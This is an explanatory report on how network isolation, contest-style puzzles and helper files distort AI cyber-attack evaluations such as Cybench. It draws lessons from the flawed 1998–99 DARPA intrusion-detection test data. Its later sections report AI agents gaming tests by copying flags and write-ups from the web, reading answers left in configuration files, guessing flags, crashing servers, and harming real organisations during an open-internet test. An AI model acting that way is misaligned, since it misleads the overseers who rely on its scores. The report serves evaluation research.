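# How network isolation and simplified targets limit what AI cyber-attack evaluations can detect

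## How and why cyber tests of AI are cut off from the world

A cyber capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can carry out parts of a cyberattack, such as finding a flaw in a program or moving from one computer to another inside a company's network. AI companies run these tests on their own models. Government bodies also test models, chiefly the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. The tests usually take place in a closed computing environment, often without internet access, against targets the testers built for the purpose. This protects other people's computers and makes results easier to compare, but it also removes obstacles a real attacker would face and resources they would use.

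Testers usually examine an agent, which is an AI model that runs commands and uses tools over many steps to reach a goal. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, describe this as a feedback loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Many early evaluations consisted of exam questions about network security, which don't involve such a loop.

### One task, from prompt to flag

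The most common practical exercise is the capture the flag (CTF) task, which comes from security contests. The solver must retrieve a hidden string, the flag, from a vulnerable system. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such tasks from four competitions. One of them, MOTP (for "multiple one-time password"), is small enough to follow from start to finish.

The target is a website with a login page and a one-time password check. It has two flaws: its files reveal the login details, and a bug lets visitors bypass the one-time password check. The agent receives a short prompt with the goal, the server's address and a list of eight files. These files are a copy of the website's code, identical to the live server's except that a dummy flag replaces the real one.

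The agent works from a separate container, an isolated part of a computer that behaves like its own machine, with security tools installed. At each step, the model reads its memory (the prompt plus the last three exchanges) and writes a response that includes a command. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the output to the memory. A successful agent reads the files, finds both flaws, exploits them on the live server and submits the flag it gets back. A program compares the submission with the stored answer and gives a score of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

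A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how far a failed attempt got. Zhang and colleagues therefore also split each task into a series of questions, the last of which asks for the flag. In one guided run on the task MOTP, the model GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly, including the last, but picked the wrong file when asked where the password bug was. That run scores 1 for finding the flag and 0.8 for the share of questions answered correctly. The model also learned from the question about the bug that there was one to find.

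### Ranges, sandboxes and degrees of isolation

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, built for training or testing. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why AISI began to build its own. In a typical CTF task, every machine can connect to every other, all of them run Linux, and the network contains nothing meant to mislead the agent. A range can include Windows machines, firewalls, dead ends and a monitoring system. Instead of just retrieving a string, the agent might have to change the state of a simulated industrial controller.

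Both kinds of exercise run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment for the tested agent. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) classifies the restrictions by whether they limit the tools a model may use, its ability to damage or break out of the host computer, or its network connections. The model itself runs elsewhere and can be in a distant data centre, because control software outside the sandbox sends the model's commands in and brings the output back.

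Network isolation means blocking or restricting the sandbox's connections to the internet and to other systems. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes how this works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. By default, a sandbox can reach only the other machines in its own test and a name-lookup service. METR requires this setting for cyber evaluations unless the work explicitly calls for more access, in which case a tester can allow named websites or the whole internet. Even a single benchmark can run under different network conditions, so two scores under the same name may come from rather different tests. Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, a ready-made version of the benchmark, offers one sandbox with unrestricted network access, for users who first acknowledge the risk, and another that filters the sites an agent can reach.

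### Reasons for closing the door

The obvious reason to isolate these tests is to prevent harm to outsiders. An agent told to break into one system may break into another if it has open internet access. When AISI announced its toolkit, it named accidental damage to infrastructure as its main concern at the time. A year later, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) described agents that had acted against real people and organisations during a test that deliberately gave them open internet access. AISI now wants a positive justification for such access.

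The law is another reason to isolate these tests. Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, and penetration testers, the professionals whom companies hire to attack their own systems, agree on the permitted targets beforehand. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford course project by Ho, cites US government guidance that stresses authorisation and rules of engagement. A tester who owns every machine in the sandbox can authorise the whole exercise, but nobody can get permission from everyone an agent might reach on the internet.

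Isolation also makes tests repeatable. A fair comparison needs both models to face the same target, and public websites change, but testers can rebuild a sandbox from the same files for every run. Ho gave each pairing of model and target its own set of containers so that damage in one run could not affect the next. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* (2025), which introduces a software package for building these tests, recommends checking that each task has a working solution, because otherwise a score of zero could simply mean that the task was broken. The package lets testers produce variants of a task with different prompts or tools, which is the natural way to find out how an omission affects the score.

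Cost explains the small targets better than it explains the lack of internet access. A CTF task needs only a few containers, while a realistic range needs firewalls, several operating systems, working defensive tools and a consistent scenario in which a document on one machine gives a clue about another. Ghanem remarks that the people who could build such a range are mostly busy defending real networks.

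Finally, testers have to keep the model from getting the answers. CTF players publish their solutions, and an agent with a search engine can find them. Hamin and Edelman call it solution contamination when a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution, and CAISI's own records contained such cases. Answers can also be inside the sandbox, so METR's system can entirely cut off a container that holds reference solutions or hidden tests.

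### What changes for the attacker

For these reasons, testers make up to three changes to the situation an attacker would face. They remove internet access. They simplify the target, typically by leaving out active defenders (people or systems that watch for attacks and respond as they happen) and sometimes by switching off mitigations (standard software protections that make bugs harder to exploit). They also give the agent helper files with the task, such as source code, a bug description, a crashing input, hints or part of a solution.

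A helper file can change the nature of the problem. Security people distinguish a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, from a one-day, a flaw already disclosed. An agent that receives a description of the bug is in roughly the position of an attacker with a one-day, even if no attacker outside the test has ever heard of that bug. (The benchmark CVE-Bench uses the two terms more loosely, for task settings without and with a description of the flaw.)

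### Cats in boxes: ecological and construct validity

Psychologists have argued about artificial test settings for more than a century. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch. A critic, Mills, objected that cats in small enclosures could not be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without pointing to anything concretely wrong with them. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) retell the dispute in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* and think Thorndike had a point.

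The problem Mills complained about is now called one of ecological validity, the extent to which behaviour and results in a test setting carry over to the real setting they are meant to represent. The psychologist Egon Brunswik originally used the term, in the 1940s and 1950s, for the correlation between a cue and what it indicates. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of an observer guessing a stranger's age. If grey hair is one of the cues, its ecological validity is the strength of the correlation between grey hair and actual age.

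Today's usage is closer to a different idea of Brunswik's, representative design. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, states the rule that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects their study sampled. Hammond accused psychologists of a double standard because they would have hundreds of people judge the character of the same one person, then draw conclusions about how people judge people.

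The same criticism applies to AI testing, with models in place of the recruits and targets in place of the stranger. In a small experiment by Ho, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini reported 8 of 11 known flaws on a simulated business website, and Claude Haiku reported 7. On a simulated water-treatment plant, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 2 of 10 and Claude Haiku found 8. A tester who used only the website would have judged the two models about equal. Each model was run only once on each target, so the results are weak evidence about either model, but they suggest that the choice of target can strongly affect the results.

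Hammond, and later Holleman and colleagues, would drop the phrase "real world" because it specifies nothing, and have researchers name the context they care about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is more relaxed about words changing their meaning, but it too warns against treating ecological validity as a formality in one's own work or using it to attack other people's. This seems right for cyber tests. Calling a test unrealistic is useful only if the objection names the real target and the feature that the test lacks. A single unmonitored Linux server, for example, may be a decent model of a small firm's forgotten web server but a terrible model of a bank.

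*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a test score provides evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure, and counts ecological validity as one aspect of it. Its 29 reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks, most of them unrelated to hacking. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

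A test can look realistic and still measure the wrong skill. Hamin and Edelman found that in at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the agent had succeeded by crashing the server instead of exploiting a particular flaw, as the task intended. Real attackers crash servers too, but the score was meant to measure the ability to exploit that flaw. Cutting off the internet would not have prevented this. Conversely, a contest puzzle may measure one narrow skill well without showing how the model would fare against a defended company.

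### Too high or too low

An omission from the test can make the score too high or too low compared with what the model could do in the setting that matters.

A test is easier than a real attack if it has no defenders or if the agent knows that a flaw exists. In *PACEbench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticize CTF benchmarks for a "presumption of guilt": the agent knows that its target is vulnerable, so it spends no time on secure machines. They built networks that mixed vulnerable machines with fully patched ones and did not disclose the number of flaws. They also put some targets behind web application firewalls, which filter out suspicious requests. The seven models they tested did significantly worse in the more complex networks than on single machines, and none got past a firewall. Those models are long out of date, so their failures don't show what agents can do now, but the drop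 in performance still illustrates what an easy setting can hide. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), which reports on a contest about industrial systems, adds that a contest puzzle always has a solution, that mistakes in it have no real consequences, and that it doesn't adapt as a real opponent would.

Other omissions make the test harder than a real attack. An agent without internet access cannot look up the manual of an unfamiliar program or download a better tool. AISI gave its agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. An agent also cannot deceive anyone if the test includes no people, although deception is among the most common ways into a real network. Testers who handle the model badly also get low scores, whatever the sandbox. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), from Palisade Research, cites several studies that reported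 poor performance from models that did much better in follow-up work.

The same test can contain errors of both kinds, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The direction of an error can also depend on the target. Giving an agent the source code is a large advantage over real attackers if the target is a bank's private software, but not if it is an open-source program, whose code anyone can read. Some omissions produce no error in the score because the test never involves the ability in question. For example, a test in which nobody is watching the agent cannot show whether it can avoid being noticed.

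### The stages of an attack

Identifying which abilities a test leaves out requires a list of what an attack involves. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses the Cyberattack Chain, a seven-stage model from the defence company Lockheed Martin.

| Stage | What the attacker does | What a sealed test can contain |
|---|---|---|
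| Reconnaissance | Researches the target, its staff and its systems | Exploration of the supplied network; no research on real people or organisations |
| Weaponization | Prepares the means of attack | Most of it, with whatever tools the sandbox already holds |
| Delivery | Gets the attack to the target | Delivery to a simulated machine; a human recipient only if the testers simulate one |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain control or access | All of it, for the flaws the testers chose |
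| Installation | Secures a lasting presence | Possible in a range; most CTF tasks end earlier |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines from outside | Only between machines inside the simulation |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys what the attack was for | A stand-in, such as a planted file or a simulated controller |

A second scheme, MITRE ATT&CK, catalogues attackers' aims and methods in finer detail. One of its categories is initial access, the attacker's first foothold inside a target network. AISI's ranges in early 2025 gave agents this foothold, Ghanem said, because attackers have many ways to get one and AISI wanted to know what an agent would do next. This simplification is sensible, but it means that an agent can complete a range without carrying out every stage of an attack.

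The middle of the attack chain is far easier to reproduce in a sandbox than the two ends, so testers have focused on it. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind analysed more than 12,000 recorded cases of AI use in cyber incidents. They concluded that evaluations concentrated on exploiting flaws and often overlooked reconnaissance, evasion of defences and persistence inside a network, where they thought AI had significant potential.

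### Uplift

People often cite these tests to support claims about uplift, the increase in what an attacker can achieve with AI over what the same attacker can achieve with other available tools. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where AI enables more people to launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where it makes attacks faster or more numerous. Measuring either kind requires comparing results with and without AI, and an agent's score covers only the first. An agent that captures 30 flags out of 40 might greatly help a beginner but add almost nothing for an expert who already has good software. Telling these cases apart requires finding out what the beginner and the expert could do without the agent.

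## The DARPA test network of 1998 and 1999

Testing attacks in a closed network caused problems before AI agents existed. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used an isolated network to test intrusion detection systems, which monitor a computer or network and raise an alarm at signs of an attack. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was paying several groups to develop such systems and wanted to know how well they worked. The testers supplied the attacks and scored the defenders, whereas a cyber capability evaluation scores the attacker. The case is still instructive because outsiders could download the data and worked out in unusual detail how the artificial network had affected the scores.

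### An air base that didn't exist

The Lincoln team first considered recording traffic on a real Air Force base while attacking a few of its machines. Cunningham, Lippmann and colleagues explained in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems without Attacking your Friends* (1999) why the team dropped the idea. No base director wants the base's network attacked, even for a test. The recordings would also have exposed emails and passwords, and might have contained real attacks that nobody had noticed, which the team would have labelled as normal traffic.

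Another option was to remove the private information from real recordings and then insert attacks. This seemed too hard to do reliably, and inserting the attacks might create artefacts, which are traces of the test's construction that a real attack wouldn't leave. The team decided to synthesise all the traffic, partly to avoid these artefacts.

The network had a fictional Eyrie Air Force Base on one side of a router and a simulated internet on the other. In the first year, three real Unix computers inside the base were the main targets. Most of the other machines existed only as network addresses, because a modified operating system let a few computers answer as if they were thousands. Scripts simulated the routine work of the staff, such as programmers compiling code, secretaries writing memos and managers answering mail. Human actors did the harder jobs, such as upgrading software.

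The team had measured which services a real base used and how heavily, and it reproduced the overall proportions and the daily rhythm. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, 2000) describes how the team made some of the content. They generated some emails from the word and word-pair frequencies of about 10,000 real messages, after filtering out names. Because the test network had no internet connection, they also used a program to copy pages from thousands of real websites beforehand for the scripts to browse.

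### Inserting attacks and scoring alarms

In 1998 the team launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types. Some probed the network for weak points or made a service unusable. Others gave an outsider access to a machine, or gave an ordinary user an administrator's powers. Each type took between a week and a month to prepare. The team also tried to avoid details that would give an attack away. If an attack used an unusual service, for example, some of the simulated staff used that service too.

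The groups developing detectors received seven weeks of recordings with the attacks labelled, then two weeks without labels. Their systems scored each connection in the unlabelled data for how suspicious it looked. The Lincoln team set a threshold, counted the attacks and the normal sessions that scored above it, and repeated the count at lower thresholds to plot attacks detected against false alarms per day. The detection rate alone would not show how good a detector was, because a system that flags everything catches every attack.

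The best systems in 1998, at 10 false alarms a day, detected between 63% and 93% of the attacks whose types had appeared in the training data, depending on the category. They missed roughly half of the new attacks in two of the categories. The 1999 evaluation therefore concentrated on new and disguised attacks, and added a Windows computer to the computers under attack. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that eight groups entered 18 systems. The best system in each category detected, on average, 72% of old, undisguised attacks and 19% of new ones.

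Nearly all the systems reached their best detection rate at or below 10 false alarms a day. The Lincoln team considered 10 a day low, since hundreds would make a system too expensive to run. The scoring was lenient because an alarm counted as a detection if it named the right victim and came within a minute of any part of the attack, and each system's score covered only the kinds of attack it was designed to detect.

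### McHugh's objections

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh asked what evidence there was that a detector would behave the same way on this traffic as on a real network. The published record offered little beyond the matching word statistics and a broad claim that the traffic resembled an air base's. False alarms come from background traffic, so the synthetic traffic needed to trigger them about as often as real traffic would, but McHugh could find no evidence that anyone had checked whether it did.

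Small errors in the false alarm rate matter because attacks are rare. McHugh illustrates this with a detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else, the rate DARPA had set as its goal. If it makes a million decisions and 20 of them concern real intrusions, it raises 20 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, and an operator would soon stop reading the alarms.

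McHugh suspected that the synthetic traffic made detection too easy. Real internet traffic is full of what researchers call "crud", such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and some of it looks hostile. The published descriptions gave no sign that the team had included any. Harmless scans also seemed to be missing from the background. On a real network these arrive so often that many operators ignore them, but in the simulation a detector could treat every scan as an attack without raising false alarms.

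The test network also carried little traffic, between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on four days that McHugh sampled, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. The Lincoln team usually reported false alarms per day rather than as a share of the detector's decisions, so the figure depended heavily on how busy the network was. McHugh estimated that the same systems might produce ten to a hundred times as many false alarms on a faster network.

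The 1998 data contained 64 probes and 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain an administrator's powers, although probes were by far the most common hostile activity in real reports. An overall detection rate for that mixture would be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. The targets were also predictable, with 45 of the test attacks hitting one computer and 28 hitting another. McHugh pointed out that a participant could very easily have cut false alarms by watching only the few machines that ever came under serious attack, but didn't accuse anyone of doing so.

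McHugh's answer to whether any of this had changed the results was "Perhaps and perhaps not." Scientists often have good reasons to use contrived conditions, but McHugh thought the experimenter had to show that they hadn't affected the outcome. A pilot study would have been the usual way to show this, and the record contained none. McHugh made a strong case that the Lincoln team hadn't validated its data, but this was not yet evidence that the scores were wrong, since McHugh had worked mostly from the published descriptions.

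### A detector that reads one byte

Mahoney and Chan (2003) presented that evidence in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*. Their detectors had been catching some attacks for reasons that made no sense, so they wrote a new detector that was simple enough that it "could not possibly work".

Networks send data in packets, each with a header that holds addresses and other control information. The new detector examined only packets used to request a connection to a machine on the base, and it read a single byte of each. During training, it recorded which of the byte's 256 possible values occurred. During testing, it raised an alarm when a new value appeared, unless another anomaly had occurred in the previous minute.

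The best version of the detector read the third byte of the sender's address. It detected 79 of 177 attacks, or 45%, with 43 false alarms over the two test weeks. The top four systems in the official evaluation, which allowed up to 100 false alarms, had detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to find.

One reason for such results was the "time to live" field, a counter in the packet header. The sending computer sets its starting value, and each router that forwards the packet lowers it by one. Routers discard the packet when the counter reaches zero, so lost packets don't circulate forever. In the Lincoln data, many attack packets had a value one lower than the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe this was because the attacks and the background traffic came from different physical machines, even when both kinds of traffic carried the same sender's address.

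Lippmann and colleagues had indeed run nearly all the 1999 attacks from a separate machine, because this made it easier to record each attack and confirm that it had worked. This measure, meant to make the labels reliable, probably also marked the attacks. A detector trained on attack-free weeks learned the usual counter values and raised an alarm when a new one appeared. The version that read only this byte caught 24 attacks with 4 false alarms by recognising the laboratory machine that sent them.

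The sender's address revealed attacks for a different reason. In the two attack-free weeks, only 29 outside addresses opened connections to the base, and half of them had appeared within the first 0.1% of the traffic. In traffic from their university department's main server, Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 addresses, more than half of which first appeared in the second half of the recordings. An unfamiliar address on the simulated base was therefore quite likely to belong to an attacker, although such addresses are normal on a public web server.

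The simulated traffic was also too uniform. Its web requests came from five versions of browser software, while the real requests named 807 different programs, some of which misspelled the word "Connection".

Mahoney and Chan then mixed real traffic from the university into the Lincoln data and ran the one-byte detectors again. The version that had caught 79 attacks now caught none and raised no alarms, presumably because the real training traffic contained every possible value of the byte. The time-to-live version caught 5 attacks and raised 43 false alarms.

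Some of the differences between the two sets of data must reflect time and place, because the university data came from a single server, not an air base, and were two or three years newer. The 45% score comes from the Lincoln data alone, so it doesn't depend on that comparison. It shows that a good score on this test wasn't sufficient evidence of a good detector, but it doesn't prove that the original entrants had benefited from artefacts. A system that looked for the known patterns of particular attacks would have gained little from artefacts.

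### What the data were still good for

The designers mainly wanted to improve research systems by exposing their weaknesses. They also wanted to give researchers a common set of data they could share without revealing anybody's email. Cunningham and colleagues had been more ambitious, calling the evaluation a realistic measurement that would ultimately help system administrators too. In their report on the 1999 evaluation, Lippmann and colleagues warned readers not to misinterpret the low false alarm rates, which they thought might be due to the light, steady traffic. They planned to check the rates on a live network.

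Lippmann and colleagues also had some evidence that their results were consistent. In 1998 the Air Force Research Laboratory ran a smaller, real-time evaluation and found similar detection rates for the systems and attacks that both tests used. But Lippmann and colleagues note that this evaluation used many of Lincoln Laboratory's traffic generators and attacks, so it could easily have had the same faults.

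The data met a need, because much other work in the field relied on private data and nobody else could repeat it. More than 160 sites had downloaded the Lincoln data by 2001, according to Haines, Rossey and Lippmann in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*. Mahoney and Chan still considered them the best public benchmark available, and proposed repairing them by adding real traffic. Of the detectors they tested, the five more serious ones caught fewer attacks on the mixed data, but for more plausible reasons.

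One finding survived all the criticism: the detectors were bad at recognising new attacks. McHugh accepted this, and passed on a reviewer's remark that it hardly depended on the background traffic or the scoring. A system that works from a list of known patterns will miss an unlisted attack on any network. The artefacts Mahoney and Chan found also made attacks easier to spot, so they can't explain why so many went unnoticed. (McHugh added that a much cheaper experiment could have shown the same thing.)

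The data may not have been fair for ranking detectors, even though all of them faced the same traffic. McHugh quotes a warning from Stephen Moshier, an early researcher in wordspotting, the automatic detection of chosen words in speech, which was also the Lincoln group's background. Moshier had found that the results of such comparisons changed with the collection of test recordings and became stable only when the collection was much larger. The Lincoln data carried a similar risk. A detector that used senders' addresses could outrank one that ignored them, then lose its advantage on a real network.

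### Choosing fidelity for a purpose

A test network's fidelity is how closely it reproduces what it represents. Engineers can install the real equipment, emulate it with another machine that responds as the original would, or simulate its behaviour with a model. The Lincoln network used real victim computers, emulated workstations and simulated staff.

This was a sensible use of a limited budget. An attack on a particular operating system works and leaves the right traces only if the target runs that system. The hundreds of workstations in the background only had to produce believable traffic. But the designers took "believable" to mean a realistic mixture of email and web browsing, while a detector could look at any byte in any packet.

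Lincoln Laboratory's next test bed, LARIAT, made more of these choices adjustable. According to Haines and colleagues, users could set the expected number of sessions for each quarter of an hour, change the overall traffic rate and add machines. LARIAT also ran live. The earlier recordings had been of little use for testing detectors that query other computers or block attackers, because it was hard to record everything a detector might query or to predict how its response would have changed the traffic. LARIAT also automated some routine work, such as checking that an attack had succeeded and cleaning up afterwards. During the earlier evaluations, attacks had failed and machines had crashed unpredictably.

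LARIAT let testers control the amount of traffic, which could address McHugh's complaint about volume but not the one about variety. Its simulated sessions were similar to those of 1999, and running more of them wouldn't by itself add the misspelled requests and unfamiliar visitors found on a real network. A test network can be realistic in some ways and not others. For example, it can run genuine operating systems in an implausible layout, or copy a company's layout perfectly but have no user activity.

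Which of these properties is worth paying for depends on what the test is meant to measure. Testing whether a detector can keep up with a busy network requires a high volume of traffic, even if it is repetitive. Measuring false alarms requires varied traffic with plenty of junk. The layout matters more when an attacker has to move between machines. Lincoln's network was flat and had no firewalls, which made it easier to maintain and attack but ruled out direct use of one common attack that depends on a more complex network.

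Simulated users also matter for testing attackers, though for different reasons. Ordinary activity gives an intruder something to hide in and a lot of irrelevant material to search. Without it, almost everything on the network is there because a designer chose to include it, and a capable agent may be able to exploit that. Many ranges still lack such activity. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) describes conventional ranges as static, with idle machines and no defender who adapts.

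A designer can list deliberate omissions, such as a missing firewall, and readers can allow for them. Nobody at Lincoln had chosen to give attack packets a different counter value, so no such list included it. Mahoney and Chan found an easy way to look for unintended differences like this, which is to test a detector that ought to fail and see whether it does.

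## Cybench: contest puzzles and internet access

Cybench, the 2024 benchmark with the password puzzle described earlier, took its targets from past hacking contests, whereas the Lincoln team had to invent an air base. The contests provided a record of how quickly people had solved each task. But the tasks were designed as contest puzzles, which don't always make good tests, and many of the answers were already on the internet.

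### Forty puzzles and a stopwatch

Zhang and colleagues chose their 40 tasks from four contests held between 2022 and 2024. Earlier collections came from contests for high school or university students, and the team wanted professional-level tasks that would stay difficult for longer. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program behaves), exploiting flawed programs, and miscellaneous problems. Each comes with starter files, such as the website's code in the password puzzle or an encrypted secret to decode.

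Zhang and colleagues rate difficulty by first solve time, which is how long the first successful human team took in the original contest. It ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Organisers also assign points to tasks, but they do so before anyone has tried them, so solve time is more objective. However, it reflects the fastest of what may be hundreds of teams, not the time an ordinary professional would need. It can also be longer than the task requires if teams leave a dull-looking task until the second day. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that times from different contests are hard to compare.

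In the first experiments, eight models had one attempt at each task and a limit of 15 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet captured the most flags, 7 of 40. GPT-4o captured 5, and the weakest model, Llama 3 70B, captured 2. No model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes.

Splitting the tasks into questions raised GPT-4o from 5 flags to 7 but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 7 to 6. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the largest share of the questions, 46.8% on average, but captured only 4 flags whether or not it was given them. It could evidently do parts of many attacks that it couldn't finish. Zhang and colleagues thought the models lacked the insights that experts take time to reach, and no model solved the hardest task even with guidance about the right method. The limits on each attempt probably also hurt the results. The models had only fifteen steps, with a memory of the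 last three, to solve a puzzle that took the first human team a day.

These scores are now out of date. Models went from completing just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 to completing 50% of them, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and later models have passed that figure. By May 2026, AISI ranked GPT-5.5 among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, based on a suite of 95 narrow tasks. GPT-5.5 also completed one of AISI's simulated multi-stage attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A model that can complete a multi-stage attack is well beyond 11-minute puzzles, though AISI's results can't be converted into Cybench scores because the tasks differ.

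### Designed to be solved

Contest organisers considered the limits of their puzzles long before anyone gave them to an AI model. Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues ran a contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that grew from 7 teams in 2003 to 123 in 2013. Drawing on that experience, their paper *Ten Years of iCTF* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of event. In an interactive contest, every team receives an identical server full of flawed programs and must repair its own copy without breaking it while attacking everyone else's. In a challenge-based contest, each team works through a list of separate puzzles without attacking or defending against other teams. The paper calls this "a form of take-home test" and would reserve the name "capture the flag" for interactive contests.

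Cybench consists entirely of take-home puzzles from hacking contests, so its tasks have no active defenders. This omission began with the contests, for reasons unrelated to AI. Interactive contests are much harder to run, so they made up only 8 of the top 50 on CTFtime, a website that tracks them.

Interactive contests also need protection against artefacts like those in the Lincoln data. In iCTF, an automatic checker regularly connected to each team's server to test whether its programs still worked. The organisers disguised these connections because a team that recognised them could have kept its programs running only for the checker.

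Vigna and colleagues advise organisers to confirm that every flaw is exploitable in practice, to spare players frustration. Zhang and colleagues similarly added a working solution to each Cybench task and checked it automatically. This guards against broken tasks, but it also builds in the "presumption of guilt" that Liu and colleagues criticised. The target certainly has a flaw, somebody has already exploited it, and the exploit is short enough for a contest lasting a few hours or days. In this respect, a contest score is likely to overstate how well a model would do against real targets.

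The tasks are also self-contained. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a contest puzzle typically demonstrates a single skill, whereas a real attack may chain several flaws. But they argue that carefully chosen puzzles are effective proxies for real hacking, and some of theirs involve flaws found in actual software. This is convincing for a skill such as reverse engineering, which involves much the same work in a contest as elsewhere, but less convincing for keeping track of a long operation, which the puzzles don't require.

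Unfair puzzles can also make scores too low. In *Learning Obstacles in the Capture The Flag Model*, Chung and Cohen (2014) drew lessons from organising CSAW CTF, a large contest at New York University. They say that problems with participation, quality assurance and confusing challenges affect how well a contest assesses skill. If a puzzle depends on guessing what its author had in mind, failure reveals little about the solver's ability to attack a computer.

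These problems carried over into AI testing. NYU CTF Bench, a benchmark of 210 tasks, comes from the same contest. While preparing it for their experiments in *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) identified 26 tasks that needed attention. Five lacked essential files and could not be repaired from what remained. A tester who ran the whole benchmark without noticing the missing files would have counted those five tasks as failures by the agent.

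Contests also exercise only some security skills. *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges* (Švábenský, Čeleda and colleagues, 2021) used keywords to match 15,963 written solutions, dating from 2012 onwards, to the topics of a formal security curriculum. Cryptography and network security were prominent, while the human aspects of security were largely missing. Keywords in solutions that players chose to publish are a rough measure of what contests contain, but this gap is plausible because downloadable puzzles do not involve real employees who could be deceived. A Cybench score therefore does not measure a model's ability to deceive people.

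### Looking it up

Lee and colleagues say that contest players typically begin by searching the web for relevant techniques and similar cases, and that nobody considers this cheating. The human solve times in Cybench therefore presumably come from teams that could use search engines. Those teams couldn't look up the answers, because nobody had published any yet.

Once players have posted their solutions, known as write-ups, testers can't recreate the original contest conditions with the same puzzle. Without internet access, the agent lacks a resource the human teams had, but with it, the agent can find write-ups that weren't available to those teams. Vigna and colleagues had the same difficulty with human players in 2014 and concluded that a fair contest usually needs new tasks. For a training exercise within a company, they thought a "do not peek" policy might be enough.

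Internet access had little effect in Cybench's own experiments. Zhang and colleagues gave two models a web search tool and took the best of three attempts at each task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 7 flags to 8, and GPT-4o went from 7 to 6. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for a better way to communicate with a server and then wrote a program to do it, as a human player might. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tool also made the agent's job more complicated, which could explain why GPT-4o did worse. A difference of one flag in either direction could equally be chance.

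A year later, some models were finding the answers online. CAISI used an AI system to search the records of its past evaluations, and human reviewers checked the cases of successful cheating it found. On Cybench, they identified three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a task using a flag or walkthrough from the internet, and one in which o3 had. They found no such cases among the other models, and described GPT-5 and o3 as more recent and more capable.

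Hamin and Edelman put the total at no less than 0.3% of the Cybench logs. That small figure is an average over all the models, most of which never did this. The effect on GPT-5's score depends on how often it attempted each task, and CAISI's number of runs varied between models. Three copied answers could have added up to 7.5 percentage points if GPT-5 attempted each of the 40 tasks once, but less than one point if it attempted each task ten times.

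"Cheating" may be a harsh word for some of this. In CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the testers acknowledge that their Cybench instructions did not forbid models from looking up flags or walkthroughs. An agent told to find a flag therefore broke no stated rule by finding it on a website, though its score was still misleading.

Some shortcuts would have remained even if the sandbox had been disconnected. CAISI found that agents had also read a Cybench answer accidentally left in a configuration file. Every model CAISI checked for guessing had tried to guess a flag on at least one task, but no guess was right. In July 2026, AISI found that models attempted several kinds of rule-breaking, successfully or not, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, depending on the model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to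 cheat*.

### An agent with orders to search

Lee and colleagues found a much larger effect on NYU CTF Bench, whose tasks date from 2017 to 2023. They added a web search tool to D-CIPHER, an existing agent in which one model plans the work and another carries it out. The original solved 12.59% of the tasks, and the version with search solved 24.07%.

With three models and the 180 tasks that Lee and colleagues kept, those percentages correspond to about 68 and 130 solutions out of a possible 540. The logs of the search version contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in 8 it used a published write-up. These attempts could account for the whole gain of 62 solutions, but they don't prove that cheating caused it, because each model had up to three tries at a task and an attempt to cheat could fail.

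The instructions also made the agent more likely to find published answers. They required it to begin with a web search, and one set included an example plan that started with research into "techniques and solutions" for the type of challenge. Lee and colleagues defend the opening search as normal practice for human players, but a player who searches for solutions during a live contest finds solutions to other puzzles. The agent that scored 24.07% had to search and was tested on old tasks with many public answers, so its score isn't a good estimate of how much internet access helps in general.

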